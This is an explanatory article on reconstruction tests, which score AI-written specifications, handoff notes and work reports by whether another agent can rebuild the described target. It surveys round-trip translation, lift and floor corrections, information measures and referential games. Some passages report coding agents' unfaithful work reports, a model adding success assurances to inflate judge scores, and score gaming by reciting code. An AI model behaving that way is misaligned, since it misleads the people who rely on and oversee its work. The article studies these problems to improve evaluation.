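# Reconstruction Tests for AI-Written Specifications, Handoff Notes and Reports

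## What a reconstruction test is and where it comes from

A reconstruction test is a way to evaluate a piece of writing by how well a reader can reproduce what it describes. Someone who knows a thing writes it down, a second party tries to reproduce it from the text alone, and an examiner compares the result with the original. Researchers now apply such tests to texts written by AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. The texts include software specifications, notes left for the next agent, briefs, and reports of finished work.

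Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to change how the shop's program pays refunds. Over forty messages, the developer settles points that appear nowhere in the old code. Refunds under 20 euros go out without approval. If the payment company's server does not answer, the program tries twice more and then marks the refund "pending", because the label "failed" triggers an alarming email to the customer. The agent writes the code, the developer accepts it, and the agent writes a one-page specification of the change.

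A fresh agent now receives that page and a copy of the program as it stood before the change. It sees neither the conversation nor the new code. It makes the change, and the examiner runs the same tests, which the fresh agent has never seen, on the new code and on the fresh agent's version. One test requests a refund of 15 euros. Another cuts the connection to the payment server and checks the refund's status. If the page omits the rule about "pending", the fresh agent has to guess the status. It will probably guess "failed", in which case the second test fails.

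The agent that wrote the page is the *writer*, and the page is the *text*. The fresh agent is the *executor*, a role that a person can also fill. The conversation and the new code are the *hidden context*, meaning what the writer could see but the executor cannot. The refund behaviour that the developer accepted is the *target*. The hidden tests are the *comparison rule*, the procedure for deciding whether the rebuilt result matches the target.

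### Sufficiency, faithfulness and abstraction

A passing rebuild is evidence of *sufficiency*, meaning that the text carries enough information for a given executor to reach the target. Sufficiency depends on the executor. An engineer who has spent years on payment systems might choose "pending" without being told to, so a page that is sufficient for her could be insufficient for a beginner.

*Faithfulness* means that the claims in a text are true of what they describe, including what the writer did and why. If the refund page also said "I tried this against the payment company's test server" when the original agent hadn't, the fresh agent's program would still pass every test, because the fresh agent doesn't need that sentence to build it. A false claim affects the outcome only if the executor acts on it and a test checks the consequence, as when the page gives five retries instead of two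 and a test counts them. A claim can also be faithful without helping reconstruction. "Refunds are now more reliable" may be true, but nobody could rebuild anything from it.

Another property is *abstraction*, which means stating what the program must do without dictating how. If the writer pasted the new code into the page, the executor could copy it out and pass, but a developer who hoped to read one page instead of the code would gain nothing. Copying pieces of the target into the text in this way is called *leakage*. Even without copying, every added detail makes the rebuild easier and the page less abstract. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), a study of specifications recovered from coding sessions at Meta, asks for both sufficiency and abstraction, which it calls "strong" and "abstract", and acknowledges the tension between them. It also calls a specification "faithful" when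 the rebuilt code matches the original, which is sufficiency in the terms used here, so the word's meaning can change from one paper to another.

### Why it matters now

Agents increasingly write for other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent hands parts of a task to several teammates that work in parallel. A teammate that has not seen the lead's conversation depends on the lead's brief, just as an agent that resumes work in a new session with only handoff notes depends on those notes.

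People depend on these texts too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that the agent's report often becomes the main account of what changed. They checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' records, and 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

Many developers still read AI-generated code, but not always in detail. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent and not every detail, and 47% said their organisations let agents review code that the same agents wrote. Osmani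 (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, withdraws his earlier advice to review every generated line, but insists that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. A reviewer who knows the intent and skims the rest relies on whatever text described that intent.

Asking a judge, human or model, whether such a text looks complete is easier than a reconstruction test, but it is a weaker test of sufficiency because an omission is not visible in the text. A judge who has not seen the refund conversation cannot know that a rule about "pending" ever existed, and one who has seen it may fill the gap without noticing. In a reconstruction test, the executor's program must do something when the server does not answer, and a test can observe what it does. In one case from Paltenghi and Chandra, the developer's own summary was specific and readable, yet the rebuild from it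 scored 0.5 out of 6, while the rebuild from a specification of the same change scored the full 6.

Tone can also sway a judge. Yang and colleagues warn that language-model judges can rely on surface signals such as confident closing language. They describe a case in which a model learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised the judges' scores without making the output more accurate. A judge does have one advantage over a rebuild, because it can use the work records to check whether a report's claims are true.

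### Round-trip translation

People who commission translations into a language they cannot read faced this problem long before there were coding agents. Their remedy was to have the translation translated back and to compare the result with the original. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, credit a 1970 paper by Richard Brislin with establishing the method. The parts line up with those of the refund example. The forward translator is the writer, the foreign sentence is the text, the back-translator is the executor, and the original sentence is both hidden context and target. (Reconstruction tests have another ancestor in signalling games, where a speaker describes a hidden object to a listener, and researchers have since sent code on round trips through plain-language descriptions.)

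Free online translation made round-trip translation popular in the late 1990s. Specialists distrusted it, but Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found almost no published evidence either way and set out to supply some. He gave three reasons for distrust. First, when a round trip goes wrong, the user cannot tell which of the two translations failed. For example, "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Second, even two human translators would not reproduce the original word for word. Third, a bad translation can come back perfect. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", a meaningless phrase that contains the name of a bird and the untranslated word "tat", and then translated it back as "tit for tat".

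Somers then asked whether such accidents average out over longer texts. He used five online systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back. He scored the forward and round-trip translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Across the 20 pairs of scores, there was almost no correlation between forward and round-trip results (−0.04). With a second measure, the F-score, the correlation was 0.61, which he still judged far too weak to guide a user. Round-trip scores were often higher than forward scores, especially when the forward translation was poor.

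In another experiment, he compared three easy texts (Goldilocks, weather forecasts, a tourist phrasebook) with three hard ones. The forward BLEU scores separated the two groups, but the round-trip scores made all six texts look about equally difficult.

Somers blamed the word-for-word substitution that the systems fell back on when analysis failed. Such substitution is easy to reverse, and BLEU rewards matching words even when their order is scrambled. One sentence that came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts", and was similarly garbled throughout, scored 0.59. Somers was cautious about generalizing from the result because he had used only automatic scores, and he wanted to repeat the work with human ratings.

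The caution was justified, because later work partly rehabilitated the method. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, traced the old negative results to copying. An English-to-German system that does not know the word "Biotech" leaves it in English. This lowers the forward score but raises the round-trip score, because the word is already correct on the way back. They trained older statistical systems for six language directions and ran them with and without copying of unknown words. Forward and round-trip BLEU correlated at −0.90 or lower with copying, and at 0.99 or higher when the systems dropped the unknown words instead. Rank correlations without copying ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, so the near-perfect figures probably overstate how well the method works. The diagnosis itself seems right, and the copying it identifies is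 an early example of leakage, since part of the target passes through the text unchanged and the executor returns it.

The other weakness was word matching, which can penalize harmless paraphrases. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, give the example of "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". A BLEU-type score ranked this paraphrase 1,947th of 1,997 sentences. They replaced word matching with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them, and checked the results against human ratings from a 2019 translation competition.

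| Average correlation of round-trip scores with human ratings | BLEU-type comparison | BERTScore comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole systems, into English | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Whole systems, out of English | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Single sentences, into English | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Single sentences, out of English | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The system rows and the sentence rows use different correlation coefficients, so the drop between them is approximate. Single sentences are also hard to score with measures that use a human reference translation. Still, a semantic round trip can help choose between translation systems but is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is right. Even for whole systems, the correlations ranged from 0.07 for English into Chinese to 0.97 for English into Kazakh, and they tended to fall towards zero or below when Moon and colleagues compared only the best systems.

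Recent uses of the method mostly evaluate whole systems. Skorobogat and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and users' ratings of models on the comparison site LMArena, though across only six model variants. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) translates English texts into 29 languages and back. The judge compares English with English, so assessing a translation into Fijian requires no knowledge of Fijian.

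The best evidence on whether back-translation helps people judge a single translated sentence comes from an experiment with 65 physicians. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed them 28 sentences from emergency-room discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, which none of them could read. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first unaided and then with either a back-translation or an automatic quality label. One badly translated sentence was an instruction to take two antibiotics. Of the physicians who saw its back-translation, 94% rightly withheld it, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality label.

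Over all 28 sentences, however, the quality label helped physicians more than back-translation did. On a score that weights correct decisions by confidence, physicians rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality label. With back-translation they went from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not a significant change. The back-translation group did better on inadequate translations and the quality-label group did better on adequate ones, which is consistent with back-translation making physicians warier in general. Even with back-translation, 69% of physicians missed a faulty translation of a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin.

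Some errors go undetected because the back-translator repairs them. Moon and colleagues mention "Kim Jong Un", which a forward system shortened to "Kim" and a back-translator restored to the full name. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) shows how training can make this worse. Oksanen planted single errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, such as weakening "must" to "should", and had a small language model translate the passages back into English. After he trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, its translation-quality scores rose, but its translations hid many errors that the untrained version had left visible, most often weakened obligations. This was a proof of concept with one model and one manufacturer, but the mechanism is plausible, because "must" is the usual wording in the manuals the model was trained on. An executor trained on many refund systems could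 supply the "pending" rule in the same way, and the writer would get credit for a rule they never wrote.

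## How the score is calculated

The examiner can correct for what the executor would have got right anyway by running it again without the refund page and subtracting the second score from the first. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) worked out both the score and the correction for code in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*.

### Round-trip correctness and lift

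The test starts with a piece of working code, x. The writer, a model M, describes x in a text y. The examiner replaces x in its file with y, as a comment. The executor, M⁻¹, reads the comment and the surrounding lines and writes new code, x̂, to replace x. A similarity function, sim(x̂, x), compares the new code with the old. In the main experiments, it equals 1 if the new code passes all the existing tests and 0 if it doesn't.

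Models give different answers on different runs, so round-trip correctness is an average over the texts that the writer might produce and over the code that the executor might build from each. The examiner estimates it by drawing n texts ("forward samples") and m rebuilds of each text ("backward samples"):

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(x̂ᵢⱼ, x)

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the jth rebuild from the ith text. In one example, Google's Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of a few lines of code that update a count of recently seen items, but only once a list of recent items is full. The first description omitted that condition, the second included it, and the third was wrong. Only the rebuild from the second passed the tests, so with n = 3 and m = 1 the score was 1/3. This score measures the writer's performance. To grade a single page, such as the refund specification, the examiner keeps y fixed and averages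 only over its rebuilds.

For the correction, Allamanis and colleagues replace y with an uninformative text, ε, such as "TODO: Implement.", and call the difference the *lift*:

Lift(x) = RTC(x) − average of sim(x̂, x) with ε in place of y

The score with ε is the *floor*. The lift is a *gain*, calculated as the score with the text minus the floor. A negative lift suggests that the text misled the executor. A lift near zero may mean either that the text is useless or that the executor doesn't need help.

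Allamanis and colleagues tested the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions with human-written descriptions and tests. They removed the descriptions and had each model write its own from the code, then rebuild the function from that description. The models are long out of date, but the patterns are still useful. In the table, pass@1 is the share of functions that a model gets right on the first attempt from the human description, and the floor is the round-trip score minus the lift.

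| Model | pass@1 | Round-trip score | Floor | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 3.3 |
| PaLM 2-S\* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

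Across the seven models, the round-trip score and pass@1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.96. The round-trip score therefore ranks models in nearly the same order as a benchmark with handwritten descriptions, which supports using it on code that nobody has described. The correlation is weaker evidence that the models' descriptions were good, because a model that codes well will rebuild more functions from almost any description.

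The lift is a better guide to the quality of the descriptions. DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 40.2% with its own descriptions and lost 30.4 points without them, so most of its score depended on the descriptions. PaLM 2-S had a lift of about zero, probably because it described code badly. Better descriptions could have helped, since its floor was only 8.5% and it solved 19.5% of the functions from the human descriptions. Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S\* had almost the same round-trip score, but Nano's lift was less than half as large because it could complete more of the functions from their names and arguments alone. A name like "is_palindrome" reveals much of what the function does. On code from 58 open-source projects, Nano's average lift rose to 7.0 points and Gemini Pro's to 21.5.

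The floor depends on what the executor receives instead of the text, and it should be the best that the executor can do without the text. Random guessing is often too easy to beat. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a round trip in which a model turns a number from 0 to 100 into a probability phrase and the phrase back into a number. If the original and recovered numbers were independent random draws, they would differ by 33.3 on average. But a model that always writes "equally likely", and always reads it as 50, has an average error of only 25 while conveying nothing about the number. Four of 19 models failed to beat this constant answer.

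Some tasks have a floor so high that they can't test a text. Before using a passage from the open-source projects, Allamanis and colleagues deleted it and ran the project's tests. They dropped the roughly 40% of passages whose deletion didn't change the results, because an executor could have passed those tests with almost any text.

### The ceiling and the recovered share

Even a perfect text may not take the executor to 100%, because the task may be too hard for it. The *ceiling* is the executor's score with the full hidden context, or with a text that the examiner knows to be complete. The *recovered share* places the score between the floor and the ceiling:

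recovered share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the fresh agent passes 20% of the refund tests with no page, 90% with the whole conversation and the new code, and 62% with the page. The page adds 42 of a possible 70 percentage points, so the recovered share is 60%. Dividing 62 by 90 would give 69%, which is too high because it includes tests the agent passes without the page.

The meaning of a raw score depends on the floor and ceiling. With a floor of 55% and a ceiling of 90%, a score of 62% is a recovered share of only 20%, because the task is easy and the page adds little. With a floor of 5% and a ceiling of 65%, the same score is a recovered share of 95%, and the page contains nearly everything this executor can use. The share becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. If they are four points apart, one point of noise in the score moves the share by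 25 percentage points.

If pass@1 with the human descriptions is a rough ceiling for the HumanEval results, DeepSeekCoder-33B's descriptions reached about 46% of that ceiling and Gemini Nano 2's about 20%. These percentages are approximate, partly because some of the pass@1 figures come from a separate leaderboard and the human descriptions include worked examples.

Published "recovery" figures often leave out the floor. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a small model summarizes long documents for a larger model that answers questions. On questions about financial filings, summaries by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recovered 97% of the accuracy that GPT-4o achieved without the summaries. That figure is a share of the ceiling, with no floor subtracted. Subtracting a floor hardly changes a score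 this close to the ceiling (97% would become 96% with the floor and ceiling of the refund example), but it changes middling scores more. A recovered share can also exceed 100%. On questions about patient records, accuracy with the summaries was 4 points higher than the GPT-4o baseline. A plausible reason is that long inputs degrade a model's answers and a good summary removes the clutter.

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) tested whether an executor could recover an arithmetic formula after a writer had turned it into a word problem without mathematical symbols. For the ceiling, they gave the executor a text known to be complete, the formula itself in an unambiguous machine-readable notation. Two mid-sized executors recovered 85% to 88% of the formulas from the notation, and 18 to 20 percentage points fewer from the best writer's word problems. A formula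 with up to eight operations is almost impossible to guess, so the floor is practically zero and the gap is a fair measure of how much is lost by using prose. For the smallest executors, however, the notation was no better than prose, because they couldn't read it fluently.

### What the text adds, in bits

Information theory states the idea behind the gain more generally. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. What counts in a reconstruction test is the quantity

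I(target; text | executor's knowledge)

The score is the executor's uncertainty about the target before it reads the text, minus its uncertainty afterwards. The uncertainty beforehand already reflects what the executor learned in training and the files it starts with, so a page that only repeats this information adds zero bits, however accurate and well written.

Suppose three points about refunds are open: whether the status is "pending" or "failed", whether the program retries twice or five times, and whether small refunds need approval. If the executor considers all eight combinations equally likely, it has three bits of uncertainty and guesses right one time in eight. A page that settles only the status conveys one bit and leaves four combinations, so the best possible success rate is one in four. Settling two points raises that rate to one in two, and settling all three makes success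 certain if the executor can carry out the instructions.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) proves the general rule that a message revealing k bits, by the paper's measure, multiplies the chance of guessing a secret correctly by at most 2ᵏ. A message with only two possible forms reveals at most one bit, so no coding of a yes-or-no message could raise the chance above one in four here.

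Their bits differ from Shannon's average bits, which don't determine the success rate. Suppose a writer produces a complete refund page a third of the time and a blank page otherwise. The writer conveys one bit on average (a third of three), but the executor succeeds in five cases out of twelve, because it always succeeds with the complete page and one time in eight with the blank one. Ngo and Huisman (2013), in *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs*, discuss a more extreme example with a secret 64-bit number. One program reveals the whole number one time in eight, which conveys 8.17 bits on average. Another always reveals the last nine bits. The second program conveys more on average, but a guesser succeeds more than an eighth of the time with the first and almost never with the second. Similarly, a test that counts only complete rebuilds favours a writer whose pages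 are occasionally complete over one whose pages are always partly informative. Counting the individual refund tests passed gives partial pages some credit.

Information also has to be usable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it contains as much information as the plain version, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any real reader, the plain version is more useful. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family of predictors, V, which represents what the reader can compute. Uncertainty is the lowest average surprise any predictor in V can achieve, where surprise is −log of the probability the predictor assigned to the true outcome. Information is the drop in this uncertainty when the predictors are given the text. By this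 definition, a writer can create usable information from material the executor already has, for example by plainly stating a rule that is buried in thousands of lines of the old program.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the definition to measure what a source adds beyond a baseline. The paper analyses the inner workings of language models, but its method also applies to setting the floor. A fair comparison gives the executor the old program in both runs and adds the refund page in one of them. If an examiner instead compared an executor that has only the page with one that has only the old program, the executor with the page might well score lower, because the page doesn't repeat the old program, even if it supplies exactly what the program lacks.

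He et al. also estimated bits, but without an executor, by calculating how much more probable a summary is given its own source document than given other documents. More of this information per token (a word or piece of a word) correlated with lower prediction error downstream, with a coefficient of −0.84. But the estimate covers the document as a whole, and the target may depend on one detail. A summary full of facts about a patient can still omit the dose that the next step requires.

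### Executors, length limits and repeated runs

The score depends on the executor. Suau and colleagues had 16 models write word problems and read each other's. GPT-5's word problems scored 1.9% with the smallest executor and 92.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Allamanis and colleagues used the same model in both roles so that one model's poor descriptions would not lower another model's coding score. This makes sense for ranking models, but it hides whether the description or the code was at fault, which was Somers's first complaint about round-trip translation. In a similar test in *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023), StarCoder solved 33.6% of Python problems from human descriptions and none from its own, because it wrote code when asked for an explanation. A model that reads its own descriptions may also rely on a *private convention*, a use of words that an outside reader would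 not understand.

Using many executors helps separate the writer's failures from the executors'. If any of the 16 executors recovers the formula, Suau and colleagues treat the word problem as sufficient and attribute the other failures to the executors that failed. If none does, they attribute the failures to the writer. By this rule, writers caused at least 73.6% of the failures overall. For texts by the four strongest commercial models, however, executors caused 60% to 97% of the failures, so scoring those texts with a weak executor would badly understate their quality. The rule requires the floor, the success rate without the text, to be near zero. If each executor had an independent 20% chance of succeeding without the text, at least one of the 16 would succeed 97% of the time.

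The tests also showed that writing and reading are partly separate skills. Gemma 3 27B recovered 64.8% of the formulas from Gemini 3.1 Pro's word problems, but Gemini recovered only 4.4% from Gemma's. The best pairing was GPT-5 as writer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as executor, though GPT-5 was close behind when it read its own word problems (91.3%). An examiner checking whether a text will work for unfamiliar readers should therefore try several executors, and the same check works for handoff notes.

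A length limit keeps a writer from raising its score just by writing more. Allamanis and colleagues allowed 128 characters per description. Muennighoff and colleagues allowed as many characters as the original human description had, but some models wrote far too little and others wrote until they were cut off, so the test partly measured how well the models controlled length. If a limit is too tight, the writer has to drop necessary details, and a low score is weak evidence of poor judgment. Shorter texts don't necessarily contain less. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a summarizer with 7 billion parameters was 4.6 times more concise than one from the same family with 1.5 billion, and the answers based on its summaries were 1.6 times as accurate.

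Repeating the experiment shows which differences in score are larger than noise. Allamanis and colleagues sampled three descriptions and one rebuild from each, with more randomness in the writing than in the rebuilding. When they repeated the HumanEval experiments ten times, the standard deviation was 1.11 points, so the 0.6-point gap in raw score between Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S\* is within the noise, while the 6.1-point gap in lift is probably real. Repeated rebuilds from one text can also reveal omissions. If the fresh agent chooses "pending" on some runs and "failed" on others, the text probably doesn't specify which one is right, and a single run that happened to choose correctly would hide this.

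The score also depends on how the examiner combines the runs. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tests whether models can encode strings and restore them exactly. It reports results for single attempts and for pass@5, which counts a case as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Pass@5 therefore shows what a model can achieve with luck. An executor that makes a new random guess among the four remaining refund combinations on each attempt would score 25% on average but 76% on pass@5. The average is the relevant figure if the next agent will get only one attempt.

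### Recitation

None of these corrections detects leakage. Allamanis and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can get a perfect round-trip score by reciting the whole code. Subtracting the floor doesn't reveal this, because recitation also produces the largest possible lift. Counting bits doesn't reveal it either, because nothing conveys more about a piece of code than the code itself. Allamanis and colleagues consider recitation unlikely in ordinary models but warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained models to maximize the score.

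Formal specifications allow the same shortcut. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on generating code with machine-checked proofs, shows a specification for a function that counts the numbers below a threshold. The specification already contains the expression that computes the count, and the program just returns it. (Other researchers have measured how much code leaks into ordinary software specifications.)

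The usual defence against copying is a filter. Muennighoff and colleagues deleted any stretch of 20 or more characters that a description shared with the solution. Suau and colleagues gave a zero to any word problem that contained mathematical notation. A length limit also helps, but not when the original is short enough to fit within it. The open-source passages in the experiments by Allamanis and colleagues ran from 32 to 384 characters, so the shortest would have fitted whole into a 128-character description.

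Filters catch copying more easily than narration, in which the writer translates the code into English line by line. The score can even reward narration. Among the open models that Suau and colleagues analysed, the share of arithmetic vocabulary in a word problem was the second-best predictor of success, after the size of the model that wrote the problem. The formula was easier to recover from prose that stayed close to it, so abstraction needs a separate measure.

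*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses a different floor instead. It evaluates the explanations that models give for their answers. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, a model might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. A reader can predict the answer perfectly from this sentence, even though it explains nothing. *REV* uses such a restatement as the floor, so an explanation earns credit only for what it adds. On a set of commonsense questions, two older accuracy-based measures gave the empty restatements high scores, and *REV* gave them low ones.

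*RORA* (2024) objects that a restatement gives the answer away, so almost no uncertainty remains for a genuine explanation to reduce. It proposes an evaluator that ignores the part of an explanation that leaks the answer. The objection is even stronger for software. If the floor were the score with the new refund code pasted in, no specification could raise the score, because the code already determines all the behaviour the tests check.

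## Referential games: describing a hidden target to a listener

In a *referential game*, a speaker describes a target, and a listener must work out from the description which target the speaker has in mind. The speaker corresponds to the writer in earlier sections, and the listener to the executor. The target is usually a picture or an object, so the speaker can't paste it into the message, which is easy to do when the text and the target are both made of words or code.

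The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version, the signalling game, in 1969. A sender knows which of several states the world is in, and a receiver, who doesn't, has to choose an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players want the receiver to choose it. Suppose a payment server is either up or down, and the sender can raise a red flag or a green one. The players succeed every time if both take red to mean "down", and just as often if both take it to mean "up". Lewis called each arrangement a signalling system. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), his point was that a signal's meaning is nothing more than the convention the pair settles into. Success therefore shows that the players share a convention, but not which one, and Denamganaï bases a proof about reconstruction scores on this limitation.

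Some worse arrangements are also stable, because neither player can improve the result by changing alone. If the sender raises the same flag in both states, the receiver can only choose the action that is best on average, and the success rate stays at the floor. With three or more states, the sender may use one signal for two of them. A refund page has this fault if it says a refund "did not go through" both when the status should be "pending" and when it should be "failed".

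### Picking the target and rebuilding it

Denamganaï distinguishes two kinds of referential game. In the *generative* game, the listener rebuilds the target from the message. If s is the target, z the message and L(z) the listener's rebuild, the players try to minimize

average of dist(s, L(z))

where dist measures how far the rebuild is from the target. In the *discriminative* game, the listener sees the target, s₀, among K distractors, s₁ to s_K, and gives each candidate a score, f(s, z), for how well it fits the message. The players succeed if the target scores highest. A typical training objective is to minimize

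average of max(0, γ − f(s₀, z) + the highest f(sₖ, z) of any distractor)

This penalty is zero once the target outscores the best distractor by at least γ. If γ is 1 and the target scores 3 while the best distractor scores 2.5, then the penalty is 0.5.

A colour example shows the difference. On a wheel with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, the target is an orange patch at 30°. The speaker says "orange", which the listener takes to mean 35°. If the distractors are green and blue, the target is by far the nearest candidate, and the listener picks it. If the distractors are instead a redder orange at 24° and a yellower one at 38°, the same listener hearing the same message wrongly picks the yellower patch, because it is 3° from 35° and the target is 5° away. In the generative game, the listener would paint a patch at 35° and miss by 5° in both cases, because the distractors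 don't affect the score.

A speaker who can see the two close distractors might say "neither the reddest nor the yellowest". The listener would then pick correctly, but someone painting a patch from that message alone would know almost nothing about which color to use. Denamganaï uses the term full observability for games where the speaker sees the distractors. Under partial observability, the speaker sees only the target and needs a message that distinguishes it from distractors in general. The writer of a refund page usually works under partial observability, since it can't foresee which wrong versions a later executor will consider.

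*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the similarity of the distractors to the target affects models' accuracy. It used records of games in which one person described one of three colour patches, or one of three grids of nine patches, to another person. Nine open-weight models read the dialogue, looked at the three candidates and chose one. Random guessing would score 33%.

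| Correct choices | Patches, far | Patches, close | Grids, far | Grids, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 97.0% | 83.3% | 96.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 95.1% | 80.3% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 93.1% | 70.2% | 38.8% | 36.6% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 83.9% | 56.8% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

The Qwen and LLaVA models are two points apart with distant patches and ten points apart with close ones. Easy distractors can hide a difference between two listeners and, in the same way, between two texts.

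Newer models would probably do better, but the mistakes are still instructive. In one round, "orange" fitted both the target and a distractor that most people would have called red when they saw the two together. The human listener chose correctly, but all four LLaVA models chose wrongly, perhaps because they didn't account for what the speaker would have said about the other patch. In a grid round, the speaker wrote "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", referring to the bottom right corner of the left-hand grid. All eight models whose answers Junker and colleagues list for that round chose the right-hand grid, apparently because they took the word "right" as the answer. The description was adequate, so a low score there shows a weakness in the executor.

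The number of distractors also sets the difficulty. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) point out that picking the target becomes equivalent to reconstructing it when the candidates include every possible object. In one of their games, each object is a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 possible objects. The listener chooses among eight candidates. Suppose a message reveals only the first letter. With random distractors, the listener would be right about 66% of the time, because most distractors would start with a different letter. If all eight candidates started with the same letter, the listener would have to guess and would be right 12.5% of the time. A listener who had to write out the whole string would be right once in 512 attempts.

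An examiner who replaced the refund rebuild with a multiple-choice test would have to make the same decision about distractors. Suppose the executor must pick the accepted program out of four. If the other three change how the shop calculates postage, a page that says only "this changes refunds" is enough. If they differ from the accepted program only in the status they assign when the server doesn't answer, the page has to give the status. Such a test can check precisely for one detail, but the four different statuses also show the executor that the status matters, a hint it wouldn't get in a rebuild. The rebuild's hidden tests serve part of the same purpose as distractors, since each one rules out certain wrong programs.

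### When the listener can reply

The classic experiments let the listener reply. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Each student had the same 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. The speaker (the "director") had the tangrams in a particular order, and the listener (the "matcher") had to put their own set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

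One speaker introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the speaker called it "the ice skater". Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

The listeners helped produce these short names. When one speaker called a figure "the rabbit", the listener hesitated, and the speaker added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. In the first round, only 18% of placements were settled simply by the speaker naming the figure and the listener accepting it, compared with 84% in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite a 1964 finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shorten their phrases over repeated references, but only if the listener can speak in return.

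The first-round descriptions depended heavily on the remaining distractors. As the pairs worked through the 12 positions and fewer figures were left, speakers used 4.6 fewer words with each step. By the sixth round, the decline was only 0.4 words per step. The number of figures shrank just as fast, but by then each figure had an agreed name that worked regardless of which other figures remained.

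Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast conversation with what they call the literary model, in which a speaker refers to things as if writing for distant readers and takes sole responsibility for being understood. They reject that model for conversation. For a specification or a handoff note, it is close to the truth, because the writer has often finished its session by the time anyone reads the text. If an examiner lets the fresh agent ask which status to use and the original agent replies "pending", the rebuild can pass even though the page is still incomplete. The result then measures how well the two agents repair a bad text together. (That may be the right thing to measure in delegated tasks, where the agent that wrote the brief is still available.)

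Comparisons between listeners are unfair if only some of them can ask questions. In the colour games, people could ask for clarification, whereas the models had to pick the target after reading a finished dialogue. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes the listener's task without interaction as strictly harder than the interactive game. Part of the gap between people and models in the table may therefore come from this difference in format.

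Being able to reply isn't enough, though. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the tangram experiment with photographs of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. The listener's set contained four extra baskets, so the last choice couldn't be made by elimination. Partners typed freely to each other over four rounds. The 89 pairs covered every combination of person and model (GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off).

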